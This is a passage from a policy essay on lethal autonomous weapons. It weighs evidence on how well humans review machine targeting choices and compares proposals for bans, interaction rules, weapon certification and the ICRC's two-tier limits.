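Mandates do often become nominal, but the argument needs them to fail more consistently than that. Bail judges erred by rejecting too many recommendations, not by approving them automatically, and Allegheny County's screeners caught many wrong scores. However, as Wilson and colleagues point out, the meta-analysis of 106 studies found that, on average, people working with AI performed worse when making decisions and better when creating something. Approving a target is a decision, so the loss is the relevant finding for weapons.

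A defender of the argument can accept that human review worked in some cases, but reply that the staff had independent information, time and authority, which soldiers often lack. Across air-defence systems, Bode finds the same mix of boredom and sudden urgency that Hawley described at Patriot. Bode's analysis draws on failures that include the shooting down of three airliners, in 1988, 2014 and 2020.

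Loitering munitions add another difficulty because an officer who approves a launch cannot know who will be under the drone hours later. These drones circle until they find a target and then crash into it, and at least 15 militaries have them. The anti-personnel models that Bode examined stay in the air for between 15 minutes and six hours and have ranges of 5 to 50 kilometres. A drone with a 50-kilometre range can reach an area of about 7,900 square kilometres.

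It can also be hard to find out whether anyone approves the attack. In 2021 a UN panel reported that forces affiliated with Libya's government had used one such drone, the Kargu-2, without human supervision. The manufacturer replied that an operator carries out every mission, but it had earlier advertised an autonomous mode. If changing a setting is enough to remove the operator, an inspector cannot tell from the drone how an army will use it.

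Bode's main claim is that decades of such practice have created an unwritten norm under which states accept reduced control as good enough. No government set out to create it. A treaty that required only "human control" could endorse the reduced control armies already exercise.

Soldiers may also have good reasons not to override a machine. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, describe a similar problem in medicine. Many American states make doctors consult an algorithm before they prescribe opioids. The company behind one such algorithm insists that its score does not replace the doctor's diagnosis, but a doctor who overrules it risks prosecution for overprescribing. An officer has a similar reason to defer to a machine that marks a man as a target, because he could be blamed if he let the man go and the man later planted a bomb.

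But not all military decisions are rushed. Mary Cummings, a former Navy fighter pilot and a professor of robotics, points out in Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019) that teams usually plan attacks on fixed targets days or weeks ahead, with lawyers advising the official who approves them. Soldiers have also corrected machines in a crisis. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged that a warning of American missiles was probably a false alarm. He disobeyed orders by not responding with force, and learned about 20 minutes later that he was right.

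Petrov's case shows that a military reviewer can resist a machine, but not how often this happens. Extra time does not guarantee a good review either. In May 1999 an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three journalists. The intended target was a Yugoslav supply warehouse about 500 yards away. According to Cummings, the maps were faulty and the review process missed the mistake. Extra time also did not prevent the mistake at Minab.

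Military conditions are therefore worse on the whole, but the reasons vary with the kind of attack. A missile crew lacks time, and no rule can give it more. The planners in Belgrade and Minab mainly lacked correct information, a problem an army can fix if it chooses to.

### Would interaction rules give false assurance?

Crootof and her co-authors are law professors who view machines very differently. Price expects medical AI to do tremendous good, while Crootof has argued that autonomous weapons will inevitably make mistakes with horrific consequences. Together they take no side on whether to delegate a decision to a machine. They object that lawmakers who worry about an algorithm's weaknesses add a person and assume that the strengths of the two will combine.

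They contrast this habit with three American regimes that regulate people and machines together. For trains that can brake by themselves, designers must keep the operator actively involved for at least 30 minutes at a time, give prompt feedback on what the system did and why, and limit displays to seven colours. Companies must also keep hazard logs and record their assumptions about human performance, so that someone can later compare those assumptions with experience. After the Three Mile Island accident, some applicants for permits to build nuclear reactors had to submit control-room designs that reflected current research on how operators work. Makers of certain medical devices must test whether the intended users can use them effectively.

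These rules count against the claim that interaction rules can offer only false assurance. Rules that require a person to be present have failed many times, but this is weak evidence about rules that require the designer to test how the person performs.

The best reply is that civilian regulators have powers that nobody holds over an army. The nuclear regulator can refuse a licence, but the US Army released Patriot software even though its own test crews had not reached the required standard. Trains also don't face an enemy who studies the braking system and tries to fool it. Crootof and colleagues present the three regimes as successes without comparing accidents before and after the rules, so the regimes are better evidence that a state can write detailed rules than of how many lives those rules save.

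An army could partly answer this reply by having inspectors from outside the service run the tests, with people playing an enemy who tries to deceive the crew. The claim about false assurance is therefore too broad, but it is mostly right about the UN text, whose known clauses call for judgment and control but include no test of whether operators exercise them.

Crootof and colleagues would first ask what the operator is for. An operator meant to correct errors must be able to change the result, while one meant to slow the process down may help just by being slow. One meant to take the blame needs no power at all, an arrangement they call "probably problematic". Bode borrows this idea and recommends that governments state what each person should achieve, from a system's design to its use. If an army had to state that an officer's job was to catch civilians misidentified as targets, it would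 find it harder to defend a 20-second check of the target's sex.

Crootof and colleagues found that the 2021 draft of the EU's AI Act required providers to design for oversight and users to follow the instructions, but made nobody responsible for the person and the machine together. A treaty that sets standards for weapons but leaves the rules for crews entirely to each army would have the same gap.

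### An autonomous weapon has no reviewer to fail

The last step of the argument, from weak rules to a ban, is the least secure. The ICRC (2021) explains that the user of an autonomous weapon does not choose, or even know, the specific target or the exact time and place of the attack. Nobody reviews the target at the moment of attack, so evidence that reviewers perform badly counts more directly against the human-approved systems that a ban would leave legal than against autonomous weapons.

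If software picks 1,000 targets, 100 of them wrong, and attacks them all without human approval, it makes 100 wrongful attacks. If a treaty forbids this and the army adds an officer who approves every target, there are still 100. In this example, the ban is worthwhile only if the officer catches errors, and one who catches 60 would reduce the wrongful attacks to 40. The worse human review is, the less an army achieves by switching from autonomous weapons to ones that need human approval, so step 1 weakens the case for step 4.

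Supporters of a ban have three good replies. One is that without the weapon, an army might find its targets more slowly or not attack at all, and either could save more people than an officer's approval would.

They can also say that requiring approval protects people even when the officer is careless, because it limits how fast an army can kill. An officer who spends 20 seconds on each target can approve 180 an hour, while a thousand drones that need no approval have no such limit. The people involved can also later describe how the process worked, as the six Israeli officers did about Lavender.

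Governments often defend autonomous weapons by promising that people will supervise them. The civilian evidence makes that promise much less convincing, but it doesn't show that the weapons make more mistakes than soldiers would. A ban based on error rates would need evidence of that too.

### What a ban would miss, and how to define it

A ban on autonomous weapons would also not cover systems such as Lavender and Maven. A treaty would need rules for human-approved targeting as well, because nominal approval could otherwise take an autonomous weapon outside the ban. The prohibition on blinding laser weapons, which the ICRC (2026) cites as a precedent, was worth having even though it didn't cover rifles, but nothing similar to nominal approval would make a blinding laser legal.

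Defining "meaningful human control" causes more trouble. According to Duck of Minerva, a blog on international relations, the campaign group Article 36 brought the phrase to the UN talks in 2014 to start a discussion, and did not define it. Lieber Institute's *How Meaningful is “Meaningful Human Control” in LAWS Regulation?* finds that early users of the phrase sometimes meant a set of processes and rules, and sometimes the point at which a weapon becomes unlawful. If states ban every weapon that lacks meaningful human control, they will argue over "meaningful" just as the supporters of interaction rules do, with more at stake.

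In *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, Amoroso and Tamburrini reply that states will find it easier to negotiate how much control each weapon needs than to agree where automation ends and autonomy begins. They treat human control as the right approach to the problem, not as its solution. This approach is reasonable for a negotiation, but a commander still needs to know before an attack whether the weapon is legal.

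The language of the "loop" doesn't help the commander much. *Lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS)* (2025), a philosophy article, proposes prohibiting weapons with no human in or on the loop and permitting some supervised ones under restrictive conditions. But *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) shows that the category can change with the task being considered. A driver using adaptive cruise control is in the loop if we count the steering, but on the loop if we consider only the car's speed. And if nominal supervision counts as being "on the loop", the prohibition depends on the kind of oversight that has failed most often.

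The ICRC's proposed ban on weapons aimed at people covers any autonomous weapon triggered by a person's "presence, proximity or contact", or whose target profile represents a person. The draft avoids the word "meaningful", and a lawyer can apply it without deciding how carefully an operator was watching. Verification would still be difficult, because an army could load a new target profile into a drone designed to attack tanks.

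### Certifying the weapon

Cummings accepts that human control often fails and concludes that states should demand proof that the weapons work rather than ban them. In her view, a person who launches a weapon from 4,000 miles away hardly has meaningful control over it. She also doesn't trust a person who watches the weapon's camera and has a few seconds to call it off, because stress and time pressure distort such decisions.

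She proposes "meaningful human certification" at two points. A senior official would certify that the target is legitimate under specified conditions. The manufacturer and the military would have to prove, to international standards, that the weapon resists hacking and identifies targets better than people do in similar circumstances. She would also end American weapons makers' protection from liability for battlefield accidents. She thinks armies would be obliged to use a weapon that did prove better than people.

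Her model is the Tomahawk cruise missile, which can hit a mapped building from more than 1,000 miles away more accurately than a pilot can. In 2019 she did not think any weapon relying on machine learning could meet her standard for moving targets, because computer vision failed to recognise ordinary objects such as an overturned bus. That judgment may quickly become outdated, but the standard would still apply to newer software.

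Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, draws a different lesson from human error. Ramos was leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in Afghanistan in 2009 when radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all seemed to identify the enemy, so Ramos authorised fire. The shots hit the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos would welcome AI that flags contradictions in such reports, and accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean. But in close combat among civilians, Ramos thinks a machine can't judge what a person is doing, for example whether a child crouching by the road is playing, hiding or planting a bomb.

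The two arguments are closer than their conclusions suggest, since both support trusting machines more where there are fewer sources of confusion. They differ over whether machines' limits in close combat are permanent. Ramos's own mistake doesn't settle this, because it shows only that people can also fail in close combat.

An advantage of certification is that a weapon can fail the test, whereas an army can always assert that its officers exercised judgment. But the testing would be expensive. To be 95% confident that a weapon misidentifies fewer than 1% of targets, testers would need about 300 trials without an error, and they would have to repeat them for cities, forests, bad weather and enemy deception. They would also need the human error rate for comparison, which armies rarely know.

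Cummings's other safeguard, the official who certifies the target, is itself a human reviewer. She says accountability is clear when someone picks the wrong building, but it was not clear at Minab. Even perfect certification of the missile would not have prevented it from hitting the school.

### Limits that do not need an alert operator

The ICRC relies less on either the operator or the software. One of its experts stressed that it does not want to ban all autonomous weapons (Al-Monitor, 2026). It would ban only those whose effects the operator cannot adequately predict and those that target people directly. In an advocacy paper, the ICRC (2026) calls this a "two-tier" approach and proposes restricting the remaining weapons by type of target, area, duration, situation and scale of use.

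Such limits still work when the operator is bored or tired. If a treaty confined a drone to a radius of two kilometres, the drone could search about 13 square kilometres, instead of the 7,900 that a range of 50 kilometres allows. If it also had to land after 15 minutes, fewer civilians would have time to enter the area. A warship's missile defences already operate in much this way. According to the ICRC, they generally work in controlled surroundings against clearly defined military objects.

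But limits cannot correct a misidentification. A rule that allowed attacks only on military objects would not have saved the British Tornado that a Patriot crew shot down, because it was a military aircraft in a war zone. The ICRC's limit on situations, which would keep these weapons away from civilians, depends on someone knowing where the civilians are. That limit would fail if a database entry were outdated, as the review at Minab did.

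Testing the crew would cover part of this gap. Applied to weapons, Green's requirement of proof before use would stop an army from fielding a system until it had shown that the operators and the machine together catch enough errors. A supervised air-defence system needs this test as well as Cummings's, which compares the weapon with people, because good software can still mislead a crew, as Patriot's icons did.

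### Where the main parties stand

The ICRC wants both prohibition and interaction rules, though many people treat them as alternatives. It would combine its two bans and its limits with requirements for human supervision, timely intervention and the ability to deactivate the weapon.

| | What they would prohibit | What they want for other weapons |
|---|---|---|
| ICRC | Unpredictable weapons and those that target people | Limits on use, plus effective supervision |
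| Human Rights Watch | Systems that inherently lack meaningful human control | A binding treaty, starting from the experts' text |
| United States | No new category | Existing law and "appropriate levels of human judgment" |
| Cummings | No category in principle | Proof that the weapon does better than people |
| Crootof and colleagues | No shared position | Rules for the person, machine and organisation together |
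| Bode | No ban in the 2025 paper | Clear goals for each person and an open choice of how much control is enough |

The evidence on human review fits the ICRC's combination of bans, limits and supervision better than it fits a complete ban or a bare requirement of human judgment. The limits can prevent some of the harm that inattentive operators would fail to stop, so supervision can help without being the only safeguard. The ban on targeting people has to rest on the moral and legal arguments, because the civilian evidence shows how badly people can review a machine's choices but doesn't establish which choices a machine may make. Supervision of the remaining weapons would still need the kind of testing that the railway and medical rules require.

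The US government is unlikely to accept this soon. In 2024 Craig Martell, then the Pentagon's chief AI officer, said he no longer thought it possible to keep a human in the loop for every autonomous decision. DiNapoli, an Army lawyer, argues that the Pentagon already applies a disjointed form of meaningful human control and should adopt it as its standard for targeting.

The United States has accepted a firmer rule for nuclear weapons. A 2024 White House framework, which DiNapoli cites, barred agencies from using AI to remove the human "in the loop" for actions critical to a president's decision to use them. Supporters of a ban can argue that the rule should be equally firm for machines that choose which people to kill. The Pentagon's best reply is missile defence, where waiting for a person could get people killed, but this does not apply to weapons that target people.
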